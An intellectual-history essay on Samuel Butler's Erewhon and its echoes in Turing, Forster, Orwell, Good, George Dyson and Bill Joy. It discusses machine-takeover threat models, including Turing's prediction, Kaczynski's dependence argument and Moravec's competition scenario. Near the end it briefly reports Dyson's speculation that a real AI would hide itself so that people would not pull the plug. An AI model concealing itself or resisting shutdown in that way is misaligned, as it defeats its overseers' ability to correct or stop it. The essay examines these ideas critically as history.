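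Turing returned to the subject in his 1950 paper, which discusses an objection he calls "Heads in the Sand". It holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He expects this feeling to be strongest among intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He doesn't think the objection needs an answer. He says consolation would be more suitable, and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls. The suggestion is plainly a joke, but it reflects his real opinion of the objection.

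Gonçalves's evidence is weaker on what Turing hoped for. He thinks Turing imagined machines that learned from their individual owners and helped to spread power more evenly through society. Part of his evidence is the mathematician Max Newman's recollection that Turing pictured proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. This shows that Turing imagined people owning such machines and being fond of them, but not that he expected the machines to spread power. Turing also said in the broadcast that people would feel humbled "as a species", and in the lecture that the machines would outstrip "our feeble powers". If machines took control, the professors would lose their position along with everybody else. Reading Turing's closing passage as a satire on intellectuals explains its middle, about jobs, much better than it explains its last sentence.

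Law (2024), in a favourable review of Bernardo Gonçalves's *The Turing Test Argument*, considers the book's most important contribution to be its history of Turing's quarrels with Hartree, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Those quarrels matter in the latest argument about Turing's humour, which concerns the 1950 paper. At a Royal Society meeting in 2025 to mark the paper's 75th anniversary, Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time". The science writer Philip Ball reported her remark in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* and agreed. He thought Turing was having fun and that this is why the paper is often inconsistent.

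Gonçalves's article of November 2025 partly answers that meeting. He argues that parts of Turing's paper that look whimsical are replies to opponents. Jefferson, for example, had imagined putting a mechanical tortoise next to a real one. He expected the real tortoise to expose the fake, because he thought that male and female behaviour depends on hormones. Within months Turing had written the paper, which begins with a game in which a man tries to pass for a woman. According to Gonçalves, he was turning Jefferson's example against him. Turing may have cited Butler for the same reason, because Trethowan had done so, but nobody has shown that he saw Trethowan's letter.

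Dillon's later work makes it harder to treat Turing's playfulness as a sign that he wasn't serious. In July 2026 the University of Cambridge, in *Alan Turing's story*, described her study of an unfinished short story that she thinks he wrote in late 1952 or early 1953. It fictionalises the encounter that led to his arrest and conviction for gross indecency. Dillon found that he had copied part of Angus Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After*, including the order of events and some of the phrasing. She calls Turing "playful, funny, cheeky, literary", and she believes that Wilson's novel, which treats homosexuality as normal, affected him deeply. So Turing could be deeply affected by a novel and borrow from it closely. But his debt to *Erewhon* in the lecture is only half a sentence, and he wrote the story after the lecture.

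### Shelley or Frankenstein

After Turing died, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that her son had been "a sort of scientific Shelley", after the radical poet Percy Shelley. Hodges liked the description, but thought that English good humour had muted the Shelley in Turing. He also compared Turing to Frankenstein, and wrote of "the proud irresponsibility of pure science, concentrated in a single person". On *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Hodges describes Turing's belief in machine intelligence as an important conjecture to guide research, not a dogma. Hodges therefore portrays Turing as serious about the machines but careless about their consequences.

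The AI researcher Drew McDermott suggested nearly the opposite in 2007, when he wrote that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley." Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, so McDermott is saying that Turing was both the scientist and the writer who warned about the science.

Both descriptions fit some of what Turing said. McDermott can point to the words "danger" and "anxiety" in the broadcast, and a scientist who didn't think about consequences would hardly have raised them on the radio. Hodges can point out that Turing doesn't propose a safeguard or ask anyone to slow down. In the 1950 paper, Turing hopes that machines will compete with people in every purely intellectual field, and he ends by discussing where to start.

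### Predictions and their jokes

Gonçalves emphasizes that Turing repeated himself every year from 1947 to 1951. He did so in both technical and popular settings, which is the best evidence against treating the lecture as a one-off joke. But he didn't always make the same prediction.

| Year and setting | What Turing said about machines | The joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1947, London Mathematical Society | Computers will take over the work of their masters as well as their servants | The masters will defend themselves with gibberish |
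| 1948, report to the National Physical Laboratory | Machines might rival people in intellectual power | There really are creatures rather like a person who obeys every ridiculous order |
| 1949, *The Times* | Machines could eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms | Machines will be the best judges of one another's sonnets |
| 1950, *Mind* | We may hope that machines will compete in all purely intellectual fields | Anyone upset by this could try the transmigration of souls |
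| 1951, BBC talk | Machines might supersede us, almost certainly within a thousand years if at all | So might the pig or the rat |
| 1951, heretical lecture | Machines will probably outstrip people soon after they start to think, and at some stage take control | Possibly the reference to *Erewhon* |

Turing joked in front of every audience, so his jokes are a poor guide to which of these predictions he believed. He told the readers of *Mind* that he saw no useful purpose in concealing his beliefs about what computers would be able to do. His repeated predictions are strong evidence that he expected machines to rival human intellect, but weaker evidence that he expected them to take over. In the BBC talk he only hinted that people might fail to keep the machines subservient. The heretical lecture is the only place where he said outright that machines would take control.

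A private letter from about June 1951 supports the same division. Turing wrote it to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, who did not need his propaganda. In the passage printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), he tells her that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do will fail. He thinks the difference is mostly one of quantity, and that a machine would need far more storage than anyone had, perhaps more than anyone ever would have. He adds that nobody will make a man that way, and that the result will "just be another species of the thinking genus". Gonçalves thinks Turing was only half serious in counting machines as a species. The rest of the passage is a sober technical opinion that includes his doubts, and none of the passage discusses who would be in charge.

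In the lecture's last paragraph, Turing asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are a genuine possibility, and says that "we should have to expect" them to take control. In the English of 1951 this "should" means "would", so the sentence commits him only to the claim that if people built such machines, the machines would take control at some stage. But earlier in the lecture he contends that people can build them. Someone who sincerely holds both claims must expect a machine takeover if people go ahead. If Turing was joking, the joke has to be in the claim that the machines would take control, since he spent years defending the claim that people can build them.

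He may have believed that second claim, or he may have been enjoying his listeners' reaction. None of the scholars who discuss the sentence quotes a letter or conversation in which he explained it. His tone of voice might have helped, but it is lost. We also cannot tell whether he would have minded the machines taking control. He called the prospect a danger in his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, but in the lecture he described it without calling it good or bad.

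### Was it too early to plan?

In 2018 Proudfoot also argued that the time to plan for either a dystopia or a utopia was "far off, if it ever comes at all". She pointed out that Turing had called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote" in 1951, and had said in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a computer passed his test for thinking. Given how slowly AI had advanced since then, she saw no reason to doubt him. She added that nobody calls space travel a catastrophic risk just because astronauts might one day bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems.

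Turing's actual phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", which Proudfoot had quoted in full in 2015. His 1952 forecast of a hundred years was also his most cautious. In 1950 he thought that in about fifty years a computer could fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions, and in the May 1951 broadcast he still expected this by the end of the century. In 2024 Gonçalves argued that language models had passed the test. If he is right, they passed it about 25 years later than Turing predicted in 1950 and about 25 years earlier than he predicted in 1952.

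Progress has since gone well beyond conversation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reported that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof doesn't show that machines will take control of anything, but it undoes Proudfoot's case for waiting, which assumed that progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time to prepare.

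## Who else took up Butler's idea before the 1990s?

People besides Turing also brought *Erewhon* into discussions of machines. The novelists E. M. Forster and George Orwell praised the book in public, and a monk used it to argue against Turing. Other writers published stories and forecasts so similar to Butler's that historians group them with his, although their work alone doesn't show that they had read him.

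A borrowing counts as documented only if the later writer names Butler, or if a witness or an archive shows that the writer had read him, because people could reach parts of the idea without him. In 1844, when Butler was eight, the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli wrote in his novel *Coningsby* that the "mystery of mysteries" was to see machines making machines. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came much closer to Butler's idea in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a Cambridge debating society in about 1867.

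Taylor and Dorin describe a machine that Marshall imagined five years before *Erewhon*. Its brain was a mass of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so the machine would learn to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that it might make others like itself, with slight variations. Those that best suited their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run for longest, which is natural selection among machines. Marshall could have seen one of Butler's early articles, which had already appeared in Christchurch and London, but Taylor and Dorin offer no evidence that he did. His own paper was not published until 1994.

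Proof that someone read Butler doesn't settle what that person took from him. Forster is the best example.

### Forster and the Book of the Machine

In April 1905, while tutoring the novelist Elizabeth von Arnim's children in Germany, Forster wrote to his mother that "Elizabeth has lent me Erewhon which I am enjoying." The Reading Experience Database, which collects evidence of what British people read, quotes the letter from an edition co-edited by Turing's friend P. N. Furbank.

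Four years later Forster published "The Machine Stops", a short story later collected in *The eternal moment, and other stories*. People live underground, each alone in a room, and a vast Machine supplies everything they need. They talk to one another and attend lectures through it, and hardly ever move. The main characters are Vashti, who is content, and her son Kuno, who wants to see the surface. The Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs its faults. When the apparatus itself breaks down, nobody knows how to fix it, the Machine stops and the people die.

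People in Forster's story lose control because they can no longer live without the Machine, not because it rebels or schemes. The Erewhonian author expects machines to win in the same way. He also predicts that people without tools would quickly go extinct, and Forster's ending is much like this. The weak bodies of Forster's characters recall the other Erewhonian writer, who defended machines but worried that the human body might waste away.

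Two details bring the story closer to *Erewhon*. Forster's characters own a manual called the Book of the Machine, one letter away from the title of Butler's treatise. Butler's book persuades people to destroy their machines, while Forster's tells them how to live inside one. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson quotes its entry on the duties of parents, which "cease at the moment of birth". Kuno also complains that people exist only as "the blood corpuscles" in the Machine's arteries. In *The Machines*, the second chapter of Butler's treatise, the Erewhonian author looks down on a crowded street and thinks of "corpuscles of blood travelling through veins". Forster could have arrived at either the title or the image independently, but he had read the novel four years before, and the two together make it likely that he had the machine chapters in mind.

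Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler in the essay "A Book that Influenced Me", which he included in a 1951 collection, the year of Turing's lecture. According to the summary in Austin's thesis *E.M. Forster* (1981), Forster says that three great books, by Dante, Gibbon and Tolstoy, were too monumental to influence him. He thinks a book is influencing you when you feel you could almost have written it yourself, and for him *Erewhon* was that book. In a line quoted in WIST's *Quotations by Forster, E. M*, he explains that books influence us only if we are ready for them and they have gone "a little farther down our particular path".

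According to Austin, Forster admired how Butler wrote *Erewhon*: the muddle, the light touch and the way Butler's opinions are "insidiously slipped in sidewise". Austin reports nothing about machines. Taylor and Dorin cite the same essay for Butler's influence on Forster and note that "The Machine Stops" echoes Butler's concerns. The influence is documented, but linking it to the machines in the story depends on comparing the two texts.

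Jonsson notes that Forster, by his own admission, was answering the optimistic visions of the future in H. G. Wells. Flaherty (2020), in *‘The Machine Stops’*, argues that Forster conceived the story as a critique of one book, Wells's *A Modern Utopia*, and responded to it at almost every level. This means that Butler probably didn't prompt the story, though Forster could still have used Butler's ideas to criticize Wells.

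### Orwell's broadcast and Trethowan's letter

On 8 June 1945 Orwell gave a talk on *Erewhon* for schools on the BBC Home Service. He treated the novel as a satire on Victorian England and recommended it, but not its sequel. He also credited Butler with "imagination of a very high order" for recognising, so early, that machines might do harm as well as good.

Orwell was praising Butler's foresight, which doesn't commit him to the forecast that machines will rule. He had worried about machinery for years, mostly because he feared comfort would ruin people. In *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) he wrote that mechanical progress might lead to "some frightful subhuman depth of softness and helplessness", and he praised Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for seeing through the "swindle of progress". This fear is close to that of the Erewhonian who defended machines. But the broadcast came eight years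 after the book, so it can't show that Orwell got the fear from Butler.

The historian A. L. Morton placed the machine chapters in a political context. *The English Utopia* (Morton, 1978), a history first published in 1952, has a section called "The Book of the Machines" in the chapter "Reason in Revolt", straight after a section on the utopian socialists.

Illtyd Trethowan, the monk who urged scientists to disown Turing's work, is the only one of these readers who used Butler against an actual research programme. In his letter to *The Times*, two years before Turing's heretical lecture, he wrote that "even our dialectical materialists", meaning Marxists, would feel "necessitated" to guard themselves as Butler's Erewhonians had done. He probably meant "necessitated" as a joke about people who think everything we do is determined. He also urged readers who believed human beings are free persons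 to ask how far "the rulers of our country" shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

Trethowan takes the Erewhonians' precaution from the novel but gives a different reason for it, "the possible hostility of the machines". The Erewhonian author instead predicts machines that people can't do without, and the complacent people he argues with expect the machines to be kind. The only violence in the story of the ban is between human beings. The Erewhonian author is also an awkward ally for Trethowan, who was defending free will, because the author argues that an engine driver is no freer than his engine. But Trethowan was writing a short letter to a newspaper, and he needed only the fact that most readers would remember, that the Erewhonians feared machines enough to get rid of them.

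### George Eliot and the germs in the air

Butler accused George Eliot of having "cribbed" from *Erewhon* in "Shadows of the Coming Race", part of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The book is a set of essays by an imaginary scholar, who in this one argues with a friend called Trost. Trost expects machines to free people for higher things. The scholar imagines that they will instead learn to repair, feed and reproduce themselves, that natural selection will improve them, and that people will lose first their work and then their strength of mind and body. Taylor and Dorin report Butler's accusation but consider the reality more complicated.

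Butler had reasons for his suspicion. *Erewhon* had sold well seven years earlier, and Eliot's essay shares its main elements, including Darwin, reproduction by machines and the wasting of the human body. When Trost asks whose premises these are, the scholar doesn't claim them as his own, but says they seem to be in the air "with other germs". This could be an evasive acknowledgement of a source, or a fair description of the 1870s, when Marshall and others had been thinking along the same lines.

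The Erewhonian author thinks that machines will become conscious, but Eliot's scholar imagines machines that replace us and feel nothing. They would be "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", yet carry out work as intricate as human language. Consciousness might turn out to be a wasteful extra that a more efficient race can do without. If Eliot did start from *Erewhon*, the disturbing idea of successors without consciousness was her own addition.

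Eliot's title comes from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), about an underground people far more powerful than we are. Butler had to defend *Erewhon* over the same book. In the preface to his second edition, he said it was a mistake to attribute *Erewhon*'s success to Bulwer-Lytton's novel. He said he had nearly finished his own novel before he saw the first advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and had avoided reading it until his proofs were done. He was then surprised by how many small similarities he found, given the "entire independence" of the two books. The best defence of Eliot is the one Butler made for himself, that two authors can write similar things at about the same time without copying. Without a letter or diary showing that she read *Erewhon*, the charge that she copied it remains unproved.

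### Robots, spheres and pulp magazines

Taylor and Dorin introduce early twentieth-century fiction by saying that other authors soon followed Butler's lead. The chronology is correct, but for most of these authors Taylor and Dorin show only that their ideas resemble Butler's.

The best known is the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers who look human and feel nothing. They revolt after a scientist makes them capable of pain and irritability. The people inside the factory can bargain only with the secret formula for the robots' living material, without which the robots will die out. Taylor and Dorin compare the play with Butler's idea that machines reproduce collectively, as a society of specialised makers, and robots do make most of the robots in Čapek's factory. But the play is about an uprising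 of badly treated workers, whereas the machines in Butler's treatise win through human self-interest.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal offered *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) as scientific prediction. He imagined hollow spheres in space, ten miles across, which would repair themselves, build copies of themselves and compete for sunlight. He also expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and he saw mechanical man as the true continuation of evolution. Taylor and Dorin compare this with Butler's 1865 article in a New Zealand newspaper, which described machines as extensions of the body. Bernal could also have found that theory in *Erewhon*, where the defender of machines holds it, or reached it without Butler by thinking about artificial limbs.

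American magazines printed many stories of this kind, and some of the plots are very close to Butler's.

| Story | Like Butler | Unlike Butler |
|---|---|---|
| S. Fowler Wright, "Automata" (1929) | Machines progress ever faster until they no longer need people to service them | They design their own offspring |
| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Machines succeed humanity | Invaders from another solar system wipe people out, and the machines try to protect them |
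| Laurence Manning, "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) | Robots laugh at humans who feed and improve machines and think themselves the masters | The robots come from space |
| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | People whom a machine looks after lose their intelligence and can't look after themselves | The machine leaves for their own good |
| Philip K. Dick, "Second Variety" (1953) | A character wonders if the robots are the species that comes after man | People build the robots as weapons |

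Manning's robots come closest to the core of the treatise. One of them says, "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!", which is nearly a paraphrase of the Erewhonian author's claim that machines have got man to do their struggling for them. Manning may well have borrowed the idea, but any writer applying Darwin to a factory for comic effect could also have arrived at it.

### Clarke, Wiener, Winner and Good

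Arthur C. Clarke knew what *Erewhon* was about, but he cited it only as an earlier example of the machine takeover idea. His book of forecasts, *Profiles of the Future* (1962), has a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man", which predicts that machines will take over. He admits that the idea is an old cliché, and traces it back through *R.U.R.*, *Erewhon* and *Frankenstein* to the legends of Faust and Daedalus. His own argument is that tools turned apes into human beings, and that the newest tools will now replace us. The first claim resembles the Erewhonian author's remark that man's soul is "a machine-made thing", but Clarke doesn't credit Butler with it. Clarke also greatly admired Bernal's book.

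Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he illustrates the danger with tales such as the sorcerer's apprentice, who can't stop his enchanted broom, and the monkey's paw, which grants wishes in horrible ways. These tales are about getting exactly what you asked for, whereas Butler's treatise is about people who get what they want from machines, one improvement at a time, and lose their position anyway. The list of Butler's documented readers is probably incomplete, and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the belief that technology has escaped human control, would be a good place to look for another.

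I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published the argument that AI risk writers would later use most. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He could have learned of *Erewhon* from Turing, who was his friend, but his argument is closer to Wright's and Campbell's stories. In Butler's treatise people still design the machines, each trying to get ahead of a rival.

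## What did George Dyson take from Butler?

George Dyson took the title of his 1997 book from the newspaper letter Butler published in 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* is a history of ideas about thinking machines, from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes to the computer engineers of the 1990s. Dyson uses it to argue that intelligence is always collective. A human mind arises from neurons that aren't intelligent themselves, and he thinks a global intelligence is arising in the same way from people and machines as networks connect them.

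Dyson was a well-connected outsider to the subject. The son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, he grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann had built one of the first computers. At sixteen he left to live in a tree house ninety-five feet up a Douglas fir in British Columbia, as The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021) recounts. He built kayaks for a living and did much of his research in a small university library in Bellingham, Washington.

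Dyson took the idea of a collective mind from Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described the state as an artificial man made up of many people, and he thought reasoning was a kind of calculation. Richard Mateosian, who reviewed Dyson's book for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro in *Darwin Among the Machines, Bebop Bytes Back* (1997), thought Hobbes's position lacked only a theory of evolution to be a coherent modern one, and he explained that Dyson got that theory from Butler.

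### Cellarius and Lunaticus

According to the jacket, the book takes "both its title and its outlook" from the 1863 letter. The jacket also credits Butler with noticing the beginnings of miniaturisation, self-reproduction and telecommunication among machines, and with predicting that nature's intelligence would return to claim our creations. In the letter, which he signed "Cellarius", Butler does expect machines to shrink and mentions machines that make other machines. But he doesn't mention telecommunication or expect nature to claim anything. He wants people to destroy the machines before they succeed us, so the outlook described on the jacket is Dyson's.

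The telecommunication comes from another piece, which Butler signed "Lunaticus". The biologist Lynn Margulis quotes it in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), her review of Dyson's book for Times Higher Education. Lunaticus writes on behalf of the machines, which plan to exploit man's enthusiasm for them until he is "enslaved unawares". He also looks forward to a time when a settler in a back-country hut can hear his wool sold in London and listen to an oratorio at Exeter Hall. Dyson concluded that Butler had foreseen something "somewhere between mechanism and organism", which now exists as the World Wide Web. Butler did imagine a cheap worldwide network a century early, but in this passage it only brings people what they want to hear and has no mind of its own.

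Margulis and Mateosian both describe what Dyson took from Butler without mentioning *Erewhon*. They focus on the letters and on Butler's later quarrel with Charles Darwin. The quarrel contributed more to Dyson's theory than the letters did.

### Luck or cunning

Butler still admired Darwin when he published *Erewhon* in 1872. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) reassesses the four books about evolution that he published between 1878 and 1887. In them he still accepted evolution but rejected Darwin's explanation of it. In Darwin's theory, offspring differ slightly from their parents in ways unrelated to their needs, and natural selection preserves the differences that happen to help. Butler thought this left far too much to luck, and in the fourth book, *Luck, or Cunning?*, he argued for cunning instead. He held that living things respond to their surroundings,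 form habits to meet their needs and pass on what they have learned, so that heredity is a kind of memory.

Darwin and Butler were closer than the title suggests. Darwin called natural selection the main means of change but not the only one, and he believed that animals could pass on the effects of using or not using a part of the body. Margulis is therefore wrong to write that Darwin saw chance variation as the only process by which living things change. Biologists gave up the belief in inherited effects of use and disuse in the twentieth century, once genetics had provided a better account of heredity, and they gave up Butler's theory with it.

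George Dyson tries to defend part of Butler's view of evolution. In excerpts from his book, published on the website Edge in July 1997 as *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, Dyson (1997) draws on the hypothesis of his father, Freeman Dyson, that life began twice. First came droplets of chemicals that could feed, grow and split into roughly similar droplets, but had no genes. Later came molecules that could copy themselves exactly, perhaps as parasites on the droplets, and these became genes. George Dyson points out that before there were genes, a droplet had no separate set of instructions to pass on, so its offspring would inherit any changes it went through during its life. He says evolution may have worked like this for millions of years, and machines may show the same tendency.

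Machines can inherit acquired changes. An engineer who fixes a fault in one program can put the fix into every later copy, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. But the droplets support only part of Butler's theory. His main claim was that living things steer their own evolution by trying to get what they want. The droplets would have inherited changes that happened to them, but they don't want anything, so they couldn't have made those changes on purpose.

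### Numbers that breed

Dyson finds a second ally for Butler in Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician who came to Princeton in 1953 to run evolution on von Neumann's computer. Barricelli set aside 512 cells in the computer's memory, each empty or holding a number, and chose the first numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. In each generation the numbers moved to new cells depending on which other numbers were nearby, and a number could reproduce only with the help of different ones. After many generations the memory contained groups of numbers that copied themselves, repaired damage and suffered from parasites.

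Most of the new varieties that spread came from groups exchanging numbers, although mutations were much more frequent. Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone couldn't explain evolution. Dyson thinks this echoes the question Butler asked in *Luck, or Cunning?*, and he credits Barricelli with reviving Butler's discredited idea of "species-level intelligence". This intelligence belongs to a whole species and lies between blind chance and a divine plan.

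In the excerpts, Dyson gives no evidence that Barricelli had read Butler, so this is a resemblance and not a documented borrowing. The resemblance is also loose, because numbers that swap parts and survive if the result works are still evolving by selection, and nothing in the experiment forms a habit or meets a need. Barricelli called a species intelligent because it solves problems efficiently. Natural selection is also intelligent by that definition, and Butler would have wanted a stricter one.

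Barricelli had a better argument, that unintelligent parts don't rule out an intelligent whole. Nobody says that a person is stupid because a single neuron is. He thought it was just as wrong to conclude that evolution isn't intelligent because dying takes no intelligence. Dyson extends this to computers, and warns that it may be a "spectacular misunderstanding" to conclude that machines aren't intelligent because no individual machine is. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a network can't be intelligent, but it gives no reason to think that the network is, since most collections of unintelligent things aren't intelligent either.

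Dyson also quotes Butler on how life began. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), Butler recalled wondering whether people were only machines so complicated that it was less trouble to call them alive. If they were, machines might become complicated enough to be alive as well, and "we were certainly doing our best to make them so". Butler thought that life must have grown out of the ordinary matter and forces of the world, and Dyson adds that it might be growing again, this time out of machines. Dyson thus presents Butler as a theorist of mind spread through nature. Butler's 1863 letter applied Darwin to machines, and his later books credited all living things with a kind of intelligence. Dyson combines the two, so that his machines evolve in the way Butler later thought animals did.

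### Hosts instead of slaves

Dyson raises the objection that software doesn't reproduce as living things do, because people write it and make the copies. He answers that the proper comparison is with DNA, which also can't copy itself without a cell, and that a program's dependence on its host makes it more like life. Butler's Erewhonian author had made the same kind of argument about red clover, which needs the bumblebee to reproduce. Dyson doesn't cite him at this point.

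Dyson's account of how software spreads also resembles the treatise, in that people do all the work, each for his own reasons, and the machines benefit. In 1954 IBM shipped its model 650 computer with 6,000 lines of code. The first release of its operating system OS/360, in 1966, had nearly 400,000 instructions, and by the early 1970s the system had 2 million. Programs that ran on many machines flourished, and machines that couldn't run the popular programs became extinct.

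Dyson changes the kind of thing that evolves. Butler's machines are steam engines and watches, separate bodies that might one day form a rival race. Dyson's are patterns of code, which have no particular body and can run in millions of places at once. He calls people their "symbiotic hosts". The Erewhonian author feared that man would become a parasite on the machines, like an aphid, but in Dyson's version the code is the parasite, if it is a parasite at all. Dyson asks whether genes are learning to use computers or computers are learning to use genes, and thinks the answer will be both. He compares the relationship to lichen, an alga and a fungus living as one organism.

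In Dyson's account, humans and machines depend on each other like the two halves of a lichen, and he doesn't propose a war between them. His preface describes the game of life and evolution as having three players: human beings, nature and machines. He is "firmly on the side of nature" but suspects that nature is "on the side of the machines". Cellarius had only two players, humans and machines, and sided with the humans. Once nature is included, people can no longer defend the natural world by smashing machines, because machines may be what evolution is producing next. Nature can't literally take sides, and Dyson offers the idea only as a suspicion. The blogger David Sasaki (2009) quoted the remark with approval and praised Dyson for being neither utopian nor dystopian about artificial intelligence.

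Other people's descriptions of the book tended to leave out this caution. The literary agent John Brockman, introducing the excerpts on Edge, said that Dyson regarded the Web as a "sentient being". The Independent's *Books* column, which was less impressed, called the book "high-concept pop science" with all the hallmarks of a Brockman project. Mateosian, by contrast, reported that Dyson made no predictions and left the reader with questions, such as whether we will remain many minds or merge into one.

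### What the reviewers thought

Several of the warmest reviewers appear in the book. Paul Baran, who invented the method of splitting messages into packets that the internet depends on, wrote to the publisher that Dyson had got everything "exactly right" about what Baran knew at first hand. The computer designer Danny Hillis, who supplies the book's closing anecdote, reviewed it for Wired. Margulis agreed with Dyson and Butler against Darwin, and said she had taken the same view in her own book. She had spent much of her career arguing that complex cells began as partnerships between simpler ones, and Dyson credits her with making that theory respectable again. Baran's letter is good evidence that the history of networks is accurate, but it isn't evidence for what Dyson says about Butler.

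The most searching criticism came from the philosopher Peter Suber of Earlham College. His *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* calls the book an argument disguised as an intellectual history. Suber admired the history and knew of no other account of early thinking about machine intelligence as rich or as surprising. He included Butler among the figures famous in other fields whose contribution to AI few people had recognised.

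Suber criticized Dyson's argument. Dyson saves his thesis for brief reflections at the end of each chapter, which Suber found plausible but sometimes oracular, and only loosely tied to the evidence before them. He thought the thesis deserved a comment that a colleague used to write on student papers, "important if true." Dyson gives many examples of groups that solve problems their members can't, including free markets, teams of human calculators and bodies made of cells. Suber thought these made the thesis worth taking seriously but didn't establish it. He allowed that it might be too early for anyone to argue it properly.

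The criticism is fair, especially of Butler's part in the book. Dyson shows that Butler believed in a widely distributed intelligence and that Barricelli said something similar much later, but he doesn't show that either of them was right. The Web also didn't become intelligent by itself. Laboratories deliberately built the machine intelligence that people now argue about. They did train it on what people had written, much of it on the Web, which gives some support to Dyson's idea of a collective.

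Suber was also reassured that Dyson ignored the robots of science fiction and pictured people and machines evolving together, so that machine intelligence would be more a "society of human intelligence" than its rival. But this picture isn't very reassuring, because people could lose control of human affairs without having a rival. If they became the cells of a larger mind, they might have no more say in its decisions than a neuron has in the brain's.

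### Bill Joy puts the robots back

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, cited Dyson in support of a much darker view. In his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products could copy themselves. He dated his worries to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him say that people would become robots or merge with them.

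Joy quotes Dyson's remark about the three players in full and introduces it with "George Dyson warns". He describes *Darwin Among the Machines* as a history of the dream that intelligent machines will do our work for us. He adds that the roboticist Hans Moravec "agrees", since Moravec thinks we may not survive meeting a superior robot species.

Moravec disagrees with Dyson. In the book Joy quotes, he compares people to the marsupials of South America, which died out within a few thousand years after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he says, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. Dyson had replaced this kind of competition between species with symbiosis. Joy turned Dyson's suspicion into a warning and brought back Butler's idea of a rival race, without mentioning Butler in the passage.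 A press report on the essay, reposted by the policy institute IATP, went further by listing Dyson with Kurzweil and Moravec as writers on superintelligent machines that could compete with people for resources.

The part of Joy's essay that most resembles *Erewhon* is a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had come across it in a book of Kurzweil's. Kaczynski thinks people will let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He thinks this will happen without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. He also expects that if an elite keeps control of the machines, everyone else may end up like domestic animals. The argument from dependence and the comparison with domestic animals are both in the treatise in *Erewhon*. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski's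 crimes but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. He doesn't connect it with Butler, and the resemblance doesn't show that Kaczynski had read Butler.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which means giving up a technology because of where it may lead. He wanted people to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Dyson's book left out Butler's call to destroy the machines, but it helped support Joy's milder version of that demand.

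### Back to Erewhon

Dyson moved in the other direction for a while. In his essay *Turing's Cathedral* (2005) he describes a visit to Google, where an engineer told him the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI". He wonders how anyone would recognise a true AI, and doubts that it would announce itself, since people might try to pull the plug. He suspects the real sign would be cheerful, well-fed people around it, in gentle and mutually beneficial contact with "a growing something else". He doesn't mention Butler, but the Erewhonian author's complacent opponents had pictured almost exactly this, and it had disgusted the author. Dyson isn't wholly at ease either, since he also quotes a friend who found Google so cosy that they suspected "unimaginable evil" in the dark corners.

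He used the title again for a history of von Neumann's computer, which he calls "a creation myth for the digital universe" on his Edge page. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2012) again relies on Barricelli for the evolutionary argument. He reports that Julian Bigelow, the computer's chief engineer, thought Barricelli was the only person at the time who understood the way to genuine artificial intelligence. He also describes a new kind of breeding, in which physical computers run simulated ones and the simulated ones create demand for more physical computers. By then he was treating search engines and social networks as analog computers, which work with quantities, such as how often people follow a link, rather than exact symbols.

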